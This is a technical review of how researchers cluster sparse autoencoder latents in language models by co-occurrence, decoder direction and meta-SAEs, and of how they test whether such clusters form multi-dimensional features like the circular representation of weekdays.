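Any two spokes have a similarity of zero, because no token is both Monday and Tuesday. All eight latents form one cluster with a cutoff of 0.10, but none cluster with a cutoff of 0.12.

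Clarke and colleagues found similar hubs in layer 0 for British and American spelling ("-ise" and "-ize"), for words ending in "-ist" and "-ism", and for pairs such as "German" and "Germans". GPT-2 has processed little or no context at this layer, so these clusters probably reflect the vocabulary and how the model embeds it. They are weaker evidence of how the model uses the words later.

### Composition in the "of" cluster

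In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, one cluster fires on the word "of" in phrases about quantity. From the text that activates each latent, Clarke and colleagues labelled them "one of", "one of n" (as in "one of five members"), "some of" and "all of". The "one of" latent is the hub and is active in every case, even on "all of", so its label is misleading too. The other latents combine in a way that their labels predict:

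| Active alongside the hub | Typical phrase |
|---|---|
| "one of n" and "all of" | each of, both of |
| "some of" and "all of", with "some of" stronger | many of |
| "some of" and "all of", with "all of" stronger | almost all of |

The evidence for the last two rows is the average activation of each latent for each phrase, which could look mixed even if every token activated only one of the two latents. The PCA plot shows that the mixtures are real, because it marks which latents are active on each token, and some tokens activate both.

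It is less clear that the language model itself builds "most" out of "some" and "all". Suppose the model represents quantity as a direction that turns gradually from "some" to "all", and the SAE has decoder directions only for the two ends, 60 degrees apart. To reconstruct a point a quarter of the way along, the SAE needs activations of 0.82 for "some of" and 0.30 for "all of". Three quarters of the way along, these activations are swapped. The latents would therefore show the same gradual change as in the table, even though the model was not combining "some" and "all".

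The SAE with the "of" cluster has an L0 of about 80. In another SAE for the same layer, with the same width but an L0 of 22, Clarke and colleagues found a similar cluster whose categories were much more distinct. The network is the same in both cases, so at least some of the mixing depends on the SAE. Clarke and colleagues raise the same possibility for a GPT-2 cluster of five latents that seem to track a character's position in a short web address. A wider SAE could give each position its own latent, in which case the apparent composition would not be evidence about the language model.

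There is also evidence that latents often fail to combine in this orderly way. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, took a noun such as "shovel" and added compatible adjectives, such as "yellow". Typically, between 20 and 60 per cent of the latents active on the noun switched off, and the loss increased with each adjective. If latents simply added up, "yellow shovel" would activate every latent that "shovel" does, plus something for yellow. The experiments covered 200 such sequences, on models of several sizes and several types of SAE.

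This measure counts the loss of a barely active latent as much as the loss of a strong one. In the Gemma 3 model that Bolik and colleagues examine most closely, about 80 per cent of the lost latents that had been active at an earlier layer ended up only slightly below their threshold on the noun. Many of the losses may therefore be small changes that happened to cross the threshold. However, co-occurrence counts use the same kind of threshold, so small changes can affect them too. If a latent for shovels drops out on 40 per cent of the shovels described as yellow, its count with the "yellow" latent falls by 40 per cent, even though the text mentions both properties every time. Bolik and colleagues argue that feature absorption cannot be the main cause of the losses, because SAEs designed to reduce it showed similar losses.

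### Ambiguity in the "how" cluster

Clarke and colleagues propose ambiguity as a second cause of co-occurrence. Their main example is a cluster of five latents in layer 8 of GPT-2 that fires mostly on the word "how". One latent responds to "how" in questions ("How did you guys meet?") and another to "how" expressing degree ("how difficult this issue is"). Two more fire together when "how" describes a way of doing something ("how doctors can ethically use"). In less clear cases, activation is split among the latents. On "how I train you", which might be part of a question or a statement, the latents for both readings fire. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the balance between the latents could measure the model's uncertainty about the meaning.

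GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so when it reaches "how", it has no access to the words "I train you" and cannot be responding to the ambiguity of the whole phrase. The latents can reflect only the context so far, such as "I think it shows just", which makes a phrase of degree likely, or the start of a new sentence, which makes a question likely. Clarke and colleagues judged ambiguity by reading the examples. A direct test would check whether the model gives a higher probability to an adjective as the next word when the "degree" latent is stronger relative to the others.

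Sentences that are ambiguous by design avoid this problem. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) used garden-path sentences, whose openings mislead readers about their structure. At the ambiguous point, a noun could be the object of one verb or the subject of another. Latents for both readings had average activations between 0.27 and 0.41, and on average more than half of the latents for each reading were active. These two shares add up to more than 100 per cent, which would be impossible if each sentence activated latents for only one reading. Some sentences must therefore have activated latents for both, though the averages do not show how many.

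A second cluster in Gemma-2-2b fits the same account. Its latents fire on possessive apostrophes and distinguish possessors that are named people ("Fisher's exact test"), people in general ("the sellers' promise") and things ("the square lattice's threshold"). Between any two of these kinds, one latent weakens as the other strengthens. But as in the "of" cluster, a gradual change in kind would look the same as uncertainty between two kinds. For example, a company is neither a person nor quite a thing, and a model could represent that without any uncertainty.

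### Groups that the graph misses

Some clusters lack an obvious member. In layer 0 of Gemma-2-2b, a cluster for number words covers "two" to "ten" but not "one". Clarke and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds a direction in the model's activations, to detect the words from "one" to "ten". The latent for "one" matched the probe's direction better than the latents in the cluster did. But it hardly ever fired with them, so a different clustering algorithm would not have recovered it from counts of how often latents fire together. They suspect that feature absorption explains why it is missing. GPT-2's cluster for months also has no latent for May, although the SAE contains one.

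Jaccard similarity misses other groups by design. Clarke and colleagues chose it partly to play down pairs in which one latent's activations contain the other's, such as the animal and horse latents. An isolated latent may therefore still depend on other latents without having an edge above the cutoff. The number of isolated latents is large partly because the cutoff is strict.

Other measures and algorithms would produce different groups. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) scores pairs by normalised mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether one latent fired reduces uncertainty about the other, relative to how uncertain both were. In the earlier table of three pairs, pair (c), the general and specific latents, scores 0.11 on this measure and pair (a) scores 0.24. Jaccard gives them 0.05 and 0.25, so it penalises containment more heavily. *Anatomy of Post-Training* then keeps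 the top 1 per cent of pairs and applies the Leiden algorithm, which looks for densely linked communities and can split a connected piece whose parts are joined by only a few edges. This produced 814 clusters of at least four latents. The paper counts firings per text sample, not per token, so latents can be grouped because they belong to the same topic.

*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) illustrates how the choice of similarity measure can affect which features are grouped together. A community based on Jaccard similarity corresponded to the C++ programming language, while one based on Pearson correlation combined two unrelated names, "Allen" and "Adams". These single examples do not show that either measure is better overall.

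We also don't know how typical the interpretable clusters are. For Gemma-2-2b, Clarke and colleagues searched PCA plots of clusters with five to seven latents for ones they could interpret. They describe the search as non-exhaustive and do not report how many clusters they rejected. They say Gemma's clusters tended to be harder to interpret than GPT-2's.

Clarke and colleagues found that even inside the clusters, most latents could still be understood individually, with exceptions such as the weekday hub. Clarke had made a stronger claim in *Features that Fire Together Wire Together*, the abstract of an October 2024 talk, which said that only a subset of what co-occurring latents represent could be understood from the latents individually. The weaker claim fits the case studies better. In the weekday cluster, for example, seven of the eight latents mean what they appear to mean.

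### Rival latents under uncertainty

Harshavardhan (2026), in *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, looked for pairs of latents with negatively correlated activations, on the idea that competing answers suppress one another. If ambiguity makes latents fire together, uncertain questions might instead strengthen positive correlations.

The two ideas are compatible, because the same pair of latents can count as a cluster in one study and as competing in the other. Suppose two latents are active only on the word "how", which makes up 1 per cent of tokens, and their activations on it always sum to 1, with every split equally likely. Their correlation is −1 on "how" alone, but about +0.5 over the whole text, because both are zero on all other tokens.

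Harshavardhan asked Gemma-2-2b factual questions from the PopQA dataset and sampled 20 answers to each. He compared 200 uncertain questions, whose answers varied widely, with 200 whose answers were more consistent. At each of 13 layers, he took up to 300 latents, computed the correlation of every pair across questions, and used the 5th percentile of these correlations as a rivalry score. The uncertain questions showed significantly stronger rivalry at layers 0 and 12.

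The reported p-values, 5 × 10⁻²⁶ and 6 × 10⁻⁵, exaggerate the evidence because the test treats all 44,850 pairs of latents as independent, even though each of the 300 latents appears in 299 pairs. Negative correlation also need not mean suppression. If some questions are about films and others about cities, latents for films and cities will be negatively correlated because few questions involve both. The uncertain questions may also contain a different mix of topics.

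Harshavardhan's interpretation of the layer 0 result, as uncertainty that exists before any attention, needs particular care. He measured activations at the last token of the question. Without attention, which moves information between tokens, these activations would depend only on that token and its position, so they could not reflect how hard the question was.

Harshavardhan then added the difference between two rivals' decoder directions to the model's activations. This changed the answer in 20 per cent of cases, compared with 14 per cent for a random direction, and the rivals' direction had the larger effect for 15 of 20 pairs. Differences between latents that are not rivals would have been a better control, since any direction the SAE has learned might affect the model's answers more than a random one. He also ran this test at layer 10, where the difference in rivalry between the two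 sets of questions was not statistically significant.

Rivalry was a less useful signal of uncertainty than a simpler measure, the probability that the model gave to its top answer token. A rivalry score for each question, based on the similarity of active decoder directions instead of correlations, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.689, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The top-token probability reached 0.808.

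### Switching whole groups on and off

Clarke and colleagues did not test in any of their case studies whether a cluster acts as a unit inside the language model. That test requires changing the latents and observing the output. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in Gemma 2 2B with groups of latents that span several layers, in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*.

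They start from a single prompt, such as three example sentences about capital cities followed by "The capital city of China is". At each layer, they keep every latent that is among the five most active on at least one token. They link two latents in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens have a correlation above 0.9, then discard latents that fire on more than 1 per cent of tokens in general text. Each remaining set of connected latents is a candidate group. In a prompt this short, two latents that fire only on the word "China" have a correlation close to 1, so a group may be little more than rare latents that respond to the same word in different layers.

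The groups nevertheless have clear effects. When Deng and colleagues switched off the China group and amplified the Nigeria group, the model answered a question about China's capital with "Abuja". Replacing the group for "capital" with the one for "language" produced "Chinese", and making both changes produced "English". The table gives the percentage of cases where the model produced the intended wrong answer after they changed the concept (such as the country), the relation (such as capital or language), or both.

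| Task | Concept | Relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts, whole groups | 96 | 93 | 90 |
| Country facts, best single latent | 83 | 83 | 75 |
| Word translation, whole groups | 75 | 98 | 64 |
| Verb changes, whole groups | 48 | 23 | 19 |

On country facts, changing a whole group of latents beat changing the best single latent by 10 to 15 points. The single latent was a strong baseline because switching it off changed the model's predictions more than switching off any other. But some groups span nearly all the layers, so changing a group can be a larger intervention than changing one latent. The comparison does not include an equally large set of influential latents chosen without regard to co-activation, so it cannot show whether the grouping itself helps.

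The groups were also fairly specific, except those for verbs. Switching off a country group left the model's accuracy at 100 per cent on other country questions and 93 per cent on translation. Switching off the verb groups reduced accuracy on all three tasks to between 63 and 73 per cent. Deng and colleagues suggest that relations such as "past tense" may depend more on the model's attention heads, which their groups do not cover.

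Deng and colleagues chose the final groups by hand, partly by looking at the effect of switching each one off. This limits the evidence the results provide about whether a group's effect can be predicted. They then tested the groups on differently worded prompts, which guards against groups that work only for the original wording. Automatically generated descriptions of the latents often didn't indicate what a group would do. None of the groups from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain, and some groups for translation languages had descriptions about programming. Groups gave better control than single latents on country facts, but Deng and colleagues often had to run the intervention to learn what a group did.

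## Comparing co-occurrence clusters with clusters of decoder directions

Clarke and colleagues grouped latents by the tokens they fire on. Grouping them by decoder direction needs no text, but the two methods' clusters agree only in part. Latents that fire in the same kinds of document tend to have related directions, though some small families appear under only one of the methods.

### Counting by blocks of text

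Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *The Geometry of Concepts*, which first appeared in 2024. They used a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b; the SAE has about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 41. They ran 50,000 documents from The Pile, a mixed collection of text and code, through the model and counted a latent as firing when its activation was above 1. Two latents co-occurred if both fired in the same 256-token block, with at most four blocks per document.

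Sharing a block is a much looser criterion than sharing a token. If two unrelated latents each fire at random on one token in 1,000, they share only one token in a million, but each fires in about 23 per cent of blocks, so both fire in about 5 per cent. Block counts are therefore better evidence of which latents belong to the same kind of document than of which ones act together on a word.

Li and colleagues tried five ways of turning the counts into a score, or affinity, for each pair. The table shows the five scores for the three pairs from the earlier table: (a) is a related pair, (b) includes a latent that is on half the time, and (c) consists of a general latent and a specific one.

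| Measure | Formula | (a) | (b) | (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | as before | 0.25 | 0.012 | 0.05 |
| Dice | 2n₁₂ / (n₁ + n₂) | 0.40 | 0.024 | 0.10 |
| Overlap | n₁₂ / min(n₁, n₂) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Simple matching | (N − n₁ − n₂ + 2n₁₂) / N | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Phi | as before | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.21 |

Simple matching counts every case where both latents are off as agreement. Two latents that each fire 50 times in 10,000 and never together would score 0.99, more than pair (a). The overlap coefficient identifies the general and specific pair, but it doesn't distinguish (a) from (b). Dice equals 2J / (1 + J), where J is the Jaccard score, so it ranks pairs in the same order as Jaccard. The clusters can still differ because the next step uses the scores themselves rather than only their order.

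### From affinities to lobes

Spectral clustering divides the latents so that affinities are high within groups and low between them. Let A be the matrix of affinities and dᵢ the sum of row i.

1. Divide each Aᵢⱼ by √(dᵢdⱼ), so that latents with high affinity to everything do not dominate.
2. Find the k leading eigenvectors of the result. Each latent has one entry in each eigenvector, which gives it k coordinates.
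3. Run k-means on these coordinates to get k groups.

For example, suppose the affinity is 0.9 between the first two of four latents, 0.9 between the last two, and 0.1 between all other pairs. The first eigenvector has the same value for all four latents. The second is proportional to (1, 1, −1, −1), so k-means separates the two pairs easily.

Li and colleagues call the resulting groups lobes, by analogy with the brain. Spectral clustering assigns every latent to a lobe, and the researcher chooses the number of lobes, so the method will produce lobes even if the latents have no natural groups. The Jaccard graph, by contrast, left most latents without a cluster.

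To label the lobes, Li and colleagues ran 10,000 documents from the Pile through the model and recorded which lobe had the largest share of its latents firing in each block. Each document in the Pile is labelled by source, so they could compare lobes with document types. With two lobes, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue, such as chat logs and parliamentary proceedings, and one for scientific papers. The code and mathematics lobe appeared with all five measures.

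### Two tests of the match

The lobes come from firing alone, so Li and colleagues could ask whether decoder directions contain the same information.

Their first test clusters the latents a second time, using the cosine similarity of their decoder directions as the affinity, and compares the two sets of labels by their mutual information. Even random labels share a little by accident, so the adjusted version subtracts the amount expected by chance and rescales the rest:

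AMI = (MI − expected MI) / (average entropy − expected MI)

The average is over the entropies of the two sets of labels. An AMI of 1 means the clusterings are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance.

The second test trains a logistic regression on 80 per cent of the latents to predict a latent's lobe from its decoder direction, then tests it on the rest. Li and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each lobe. If one lobe held 80 per cent of the latents and two others held 10 per cent each, always guessing the largest lobe would be right 80 per cent of the time but have a balanced accuracy of 33 per cent.

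Phi gave the best match in both tests. To build null models, Li and colleagues shuffled the labels of the direction-based clusters in the first test and replaced the decoder directions with random ones in the second. The real results were 954 and 74 standard deviations above those of the null models.

Those numbers rule out chance, but they do not measure how close the match is. With 16,000 latents, even a loose match would be very unlikely to arise by accident. Suppose both clusterings had ten equal groups. By a rough calculation (not one of Li and colleagues' own), the AMI for shuffled labels would have a standard deviation of only about 0.0002, so 954 standard deviations would correspond to an AMI of about 0.16. The regression's baseline varies more because it has only about 3,300 latents to test on, and 74 standard deviations would mean a balanced accuracy of about 49 per cent, compared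 with 10 per cent for guessing. Either result would show a real relationship, but not one close enough to justify using one clustering in place of the other.

Both null models also remove every connection between directions and text, so rejecting them shows only that some connection exists. That connection could be simple. For example, if the model's activations on code all share a component, latents that fire on code may each have a little of it in their decoder directions. The lobe would then reflect the type of document rather than a functional unit like a region of the brain. A stricter test would check whether latents that fire together within one type of document still have similar directions. Li and colleagues say they have not explained why the structure forms.

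They do have some evidence at a finer scale. In an appendix, they paired each latent with its nearest neighbours by cosine similarity and computed phi for each pair. Closer neighbours had higher phi than random pairs at layer 12, and the effect was weaker at layer 0.

### HDBSCAN on the decoder

In *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters* (2024), a group that signs itself Team Steer clustered latents from decoder directions alone, for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2b. HDBSCAN looks for regions where points are dense and leaves the others unassigned. With distance defined as one minus cosine similarity, it works as follows:

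1. For each latent, find the distance to its mth nearest neighbour. This is the latent's core distance, which is small in dense regions.
2. Redefine the distance between two latents as the largest of three numbers: their actual distance and their two core distances.
3. Link all pairs closer than some cutoff, then lower the cutoff gradually so that the groups break apart. Keep the groups that survive over a long range of cutoffs, and label the remaining latents as noise.

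Because of step 2, a pair of near-duplicates doesn't count as a dense region. Two latents with a cosine similarity of 0.9 are 0.1 apart. But if m is 3 and, for each latent, its third-nearest neighbour has a cosine similarity of 0.2 to it, both core distances are 0.8, and HDBSCAN treats the pair as 0.8 apart.

Team Steer set m to 3, allowed clusters as small as three latents, and labelled over 90 per cent of latents as noise in every layer of Gemma-2-2b. The best result was in one layer of GPT-2, where about 35 per cent of latents belonged to a cluster.

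The clusters they describe are coherent. One in layer 0 of GPT-2 has 17 latents for compass directions, including four for forms of "north" and one for "northeast". In layer 5, they found a cluster for different senses of "side" and another that contains latents for days of the week and a latent for "Yesterday". A cluster of 11 latents in layer 8 relates to cooking, though GPT-4o mini had described some of them as responding to punctuation or numerical values. The direction for numerals in recipes thus seems to partly overlap with the direction for cooking, so the latents for recipes and numerals will not be perpendicular in every SAE, as they were in the earlier example.

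Team Steer chose these examples by hand and did not score the clusters as a whole. In reply to a reader, they said k-means and agglomerative clustering had given mixed results.

Latents labelled "noise" have too few close neighbours, but they may be perfectly interpretable. Unrelated directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a latent for an unusual concept may have no close neighbours. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports a similar pattern in Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12, where latents have closer nearest neighbours than random directions would, but few have near-duplicates. In some of these SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour.

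Where decoder directions do cluster, they are partly redundant. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* compares the number of latents in each cluster of more than three directions with the number of dimensions needed to capture 80 per cent of the cluster's variance. The median ratio of latents to dimensions was 2.18 for a GPT-2 SAE and 1.67 for a Mistral-7B SAE. This ratio can exceed 1 even without redundancy. For example, ten perpendicular directions need only eight dimensions to reach 80 per cent, a ratio of 1.25.

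Directions can also be similar for reasons unrelated to meaning. Li and colleagues looked for pairs of latents whose directions differ in the same way, such as those for countries and their capitals, and at first found mostly noise. When they examined the model's own activations at layer 0, the main axis of difference between related words tracked word length.

### Monday and Tuesday

The comparison depends heavily on how co-firing is counted, as the days of the week show. Suppose the latents for Monday and Tuesday each fire on 1,000 of a million tokens, but never on the same token. If the text is divided into roughly 3,900 blocks of 256 tokens, each latent might fire in 400 blocks, and the two might share 200 of these because schedules and news reports often name several days.

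| What is counted | Shared | Expected by chance | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 0 | 1 | −0.001 |
| Blocks of 256 tokens | 200 | 41 | 0.44 |
| The 7,000 tokens that name a day | 0 | 143 | −0.17 |

The latents for Monday and Tuesday look unrelated when co-occurrence is counted over all tokens, look closely related when it is counted by block, and clearly exclude one another when it is counted only among names of days. Their decoder directions don't depend on how co-occurrence is counted. In Team Steer's layer 5 cluster, these directions were similar enough to form a dense group. Clarke and colleagues also found a weekday cluster, in layer 0, but its days were linked only through the latent that marks a missing space.

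In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, chose three latents each for days, colours and temperature, and compared five ways of scoring pairs of latents. Decoder cosine similarity and the correlation between activation strengths failed to separate the three concepts. The probability that one latent fires given that another does separated them well, as did an Ising model.

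An Ising model gives each latent a value sᵢ of 1 when it is on and −1 when it is off, and fits

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The first sum runs over pairs of latents. The parameter hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires, and Jᵢⱼ for the direct link between latents i and j after allowing for all the others. A strongly negative Jᵢⱼ means that the two latents exclude each other, which can be a reason to group them. The model therefore suits latents for days of the week better than Jaccard similarity does, but it needs a lot of text. The two latents in the table would fire together on only one token in a million by chance, so finding no such token is hardly evidence that they exclude each other.

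The comparison covers only nine latents, and the way Bhalla and colleagues selected them may have put cosine similarity at a disadvantage. In another test, they added latents one at a time according to how much of the remaining variance each explained. If they used the same ranking here, it would tend to skip a latent whose direction was close to one already chosen. They also applied the Ising model without labels and recovered groups for colours, temperature, political bias and measurement error in scientific text. They caution that such groups are unreliable when latents have mixed roles.

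### When a latent fires and what it adds

A latent's decoder direction can be a poor guide to when it fires, because the encoder and the selection rule alone determine firing. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes latents whose decoder direction matches a target feature but which hardly ever fire for it, because TopK selects other latents instead. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that cosine similarity does not measure whether two latents are active on the same tokens.

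*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) takes the opposing position, that decoder similarity is the right measure of whether two latents are redundant, because similar encoders may reflect only the pressure for sparsity. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) supports part of this with an experiment that added latents one at a time from a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents to one with 768. Latents whose highest cosine similarity to the smaller SAE's latents was below 0.7 tended to improve its reconstruction, while more similar ones tended to make it worse because the combined SAE then represented the same information twice. The paper used a threshold of 0.4 for Gemma Scope SAEs, so no single value of cosine similarity marks redundancy in every SAE. The experiment also concerns what latents contribute when they fire, so it doesn't support using directions as a substitute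 for co-occurrence counts.

Latents can also be clustered by their encoder weights, as Gao and colleagues did in an appendix to test whether latents fall into groups that each read from a separate subspace of the activations. They stacked the latents' encoder vectors into a matrix and computed its singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the vectors' total squared length they account for. If the groups were perfectly separate, each latent would project onto only one subset of these directions. After sorting latents by how similarly they projected, they saw two fuzzy groups. About 25 per cent of latents projected mostly onto one quarter of the dimensions, and the rest projected mostly onto the other three quarters. They do not specify whether the SAE came from GPT-2 Small or GPT-4.

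The two groups differ in how many different tokens their latents respond to. To measure this, Gao and colleagues computed an effective number of tokens for each latent from its squared activations on every token in the vocabulary. The number is k for a latent that responds equally to k tokens and to no others. It was below 100 for every latent in the smaller group but reached 1,000 for some in the larger group.

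Gao and colleagues conclude that the model's activations seem to consist of two separate subspaces. They also note that latents in the smaller group tend to have longer encoder vectors, which can strongly influence how the decomposition separates the two groups. A vector twice as long has four times the weight in the decomposition, so the leading directions may partly follow the long vectors. Scaling all the encoder vectors to the same length before the decomposition would test this. Even if vector length explained much of the split, the difference in vocabulary would still need an explanation.

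### Meta-SAEs

HDBSCAN and spectral clustering put each latent in at most one group. But a latent for Albert Einstein might reasonably belong with latents for scientists, for famous people and for Germany. Bart Bussmann, Michael Pearce, Patrick Leask and colleagues (2024), in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, allow this by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It approximates each direction wᵢ as a sparse sum of shared directions vⱼ, plus a constant:

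wᵢ ≈ Σⱼ mᵢⱼvⱼ + c

The hidden units of this second SAE, the meta-SAE, are called meta-latents. Each meta-latent j has its own direction vⱼ, and mᵢⱼ is its activation on latent i. Latents that activate the same meta-latent form a group. The first SAE, for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, has 49,152 latents, each of which is one training example for the meta-SAE. The meta-SAE has 2,304 meta-latents, and each latent activates about four of them. The Einstein latent activates meta-latents for science, prominent figures, astronomy, German names, electricity and words beginning with a capital E.

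*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* reports that the meta-SAE explains only 55 per cent of the variance in decoder directions. The paper tests whether the meta-SAE's groups make sense by giving GPT-4o mini descriptions of the meta-latents active for a latent and asking it to pick that latent's description out of five. It picked correctly for 73 per cent of 1,000 latents, compared with 20 per cent by chance. However, the four wrong options described random latents, so recognising one part, such as sport in the case of rugby, would often be enough. The most frequent meta-latent, active for 2 per cent of latents, had no clear meaning.

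Meta-latents resemble the latents of a smaller SAE. When Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues replaced each vⱼ with the most similar decoder direction from an ordinary SAE and retrained the meta-SAE's encoder, reconstruction was only slightly worse. The groupings based on them were less alike. In one graph, the researchers linked pairs of latents that shared a meta-latent, and in another, pairs that were similar to the same latent in an SAE of size 3,072. The graphs had equal numbers of links, but only 29 per cent of the links matched.

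Their steering experiment gives some evidence that a latent's meta-latents can act separately. Switching off the Tokyo latent and switching on the Paris one shifted GPT-2's predictions towards France, French, Europe and the euro in sentences about Tokyo. Removing three of Tokyo's meta-latents and adding one for features of Romance languages changed the predicted language and currency but not the country or continent. However, the researchers found this combination by trying every one, and not all the successful combinations made sense. For example, adding a meta-latent for the letters "-us" changed the predicted country to France. The tests covered only a few cities, and some of the differences in probability were small.

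The meta-SAE also weakens the idea that decoder clusters are independent of the text. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues argue that an SAE can use fewer active latents by building "German" and "scientist" into the direction for Einstein, because text about Einstein nearly always involves both. If so, co-occurrence in the training text shapes the decoder directions, and two latents may have similar directions because both include a concept that often occurs with them.

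### Clusters as a way to browse

Clusters can be useful for finding latents even when it is unclear what causes the clusters. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) presents an interactive map of 36,864 latents from a SmolLM2 SAE. For each latent, GPT-5 mini wrote a short description from the 16 contexts that activated it most, and another model embedded the description. The map groups latents with similar descriptions and shows only the best-connected ones, called landmarks, at the top level. Selecting a landmark opens the latents around it.

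In Marcílio-Jr and Eler's case study, a punctuation region of the map contained a rare latent for dashes and list markers. One landmark for symbols expanded into 20 latents that distinguished programming tokens, placeholders and list separators. They report no user study or accuracy score, so it is unknown whether the map helps people find latents faster than a text search would.

The map groups latents by their descriptions, so a wrong description can put a latent in the wrong place. Team Steer's cooking latents that GPT-4o mini described as punctuation would probably appear among the punctuation latents. The hub of Clarke and colleagues' weekday cluster might appear beside Tuesday. A map based on HDBSCAN would keep the cooking latents together, but it would omit more than 90% of the latents in Gemma-2-2b.

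## Testing whether a cluster represents one multi-dimensional feature

Latents for the days of the week form clusters in several SAEs. The network may have seven separate but related features, or it may have a single feature, the day, whose value takes more than one number to describe. Co-firing and similar decoder directions are compatible with both possibilities, so distinguishing them requires a definition of a multi-dimensional feature and a test for it.

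### When a feature splits into parts

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a d-dimensional feature as a function that gives a list of d numbers for every input on which the feature is active. Over a body of text, these lists have a probability distribution. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the coordinates splits them into two parts, a and b, in one of two ways:

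- **Separable:** the parts are independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude might be an example.
- **Mixture:** the distribution consists of pieces that do not overlap, and one piece has fewer dimensions than the whole. An example is dog breeds, if each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time.

If no rotation and shift does either, the feature is irreducible. Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two indices that measure how close a feature comes. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the parts:

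S(f) = min I(a; b)

A low S means the feature nearly splits into independent parts. In two dimensions, Engels and colleagues try 1,000 rotations and estimate the mutual information for each from a 40 × 40 grid of counts.

The mixture index is

M(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

where the maximum is over all directions v and offsets c, and ε is 0.1. In two dimensions, this means searching for the narrow strip that contains the largest share of the points. A high M means that many of the points lie close to a single line.

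The table applies the formulas to three simple distributions. (The values are not Engels and colleagues' own.)

| Distribution | S (bits) | M |
|---|---|---|
| Points spread evenly around a circle | about 2.5 | 0.22 |
| Two independent Gaussian coordinates | 0 | 0.08 |
| Two equally common features, never active together | at most 1 | at least 0.5 |

On a circle, each horizontal position allows at most two vertical positions, and the same is true after any rotation, so S is high. If two features are never active together, half the points are exactly zero on the second axis, and a strip along the first axis contains all of that half. The independent coordinates have a lower M than the circle, so M cannot identify an irreducible feature by itself. An irreducible feature should have both a high S and a low M.

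### From clusters to circles

Engels and colleagues expected to find such features by clustering decoder directions. An SAE could cover a two-dimensional feature with two latents, but both would have to be active for most of its values. A sparsity penalty instead favours learning many latents that point in different directions within the plane, with only a few active at a time. Neighbouring latents then have similar directions, so linking similar directions should join the whole set. On artificial data with two circles in perpendicular planes, spectral clustering recovered both circles.

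For GPT-2 Small, they divided about 25,000 latents from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters and inspected about half of the clusters by eye. For each cluster, they reconstructed the activations from that cluster's latents alone, left out tokens where none of those latents fired, and applied PCA. Days of the week, months of the year, and years of the twentieth century each formed a ring in calendar order. The rings usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component measured intensity, so the full shape was closer to a cone.

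Mistral 7B's SAE had 65,536 latents, too many for spectral clustering. Engels and colleagues instead linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected group of latents as a cluster. They inspected about 2,000 of the 2,700 clusters and again found rings for days of the week and months, but no other clearly irreducible features.

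Anyone who looks through enough plots can find a ring by chance. As a check, Engels and colleagues ranked all 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by S × (1 − M). Days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. Each score was an average over several PCA planes, so a single projection could not determine it. Months fell to 105th when the indices were combined differently. The ranking shows that the rings are unusual among GPT-2's clusters, but not how well random sets of latents would score.

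A cluster's rank also depends on how evenly its members appear in the text. If half the tokens in the weekday cluster were "Sunday", and all of them gave nearly the same activation, a strip through that activation would contain half the data and M would be at least 0.5.

### Whether the model computes with the circle

The interventions are stronger evidence than the plots because they do not depend on how a projection looks. Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", covering all 49 combinations of seven days and seven durations. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 has a ring for days but answered 8 correctly, about what guessing would give, so its ring is not evidence that it can do this arithmetic.

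For Mistral and Llama, they fitted a probe that maps the activation on the day's token to a point on a circle:

(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7)), where d is the number of the day

They then replaced this point with the point for another day and set everything else in the activation to its average over the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole layer's activation. It usually worked better than replacing the first five principal components, which is evidence against the idea that any high-variance subspace would work. Every day appeared equally often, so the frequency of day names in text could not have caused the effect.

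Intervening on the ring that clustering had found in Mistral also worked. At layer 8, a probe fitted within the SAE cluster's plane moved the average logit difference (the original answer's score minus the target's) to −2.01, compared with −2.58 for a probe fitted directly to the activations. At layer 6, the layer 8 probe from the cluster's plane still gave −2.32, but the direct layer 8 probe failed, giving 0.03. This is good evidence that the network uses what the clustering found.

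However, the probe was fitted to a circle, and the main experiment only moved activations from one day's position to another's, so the experiment would also succeed if the days were seven separate points in a plane.

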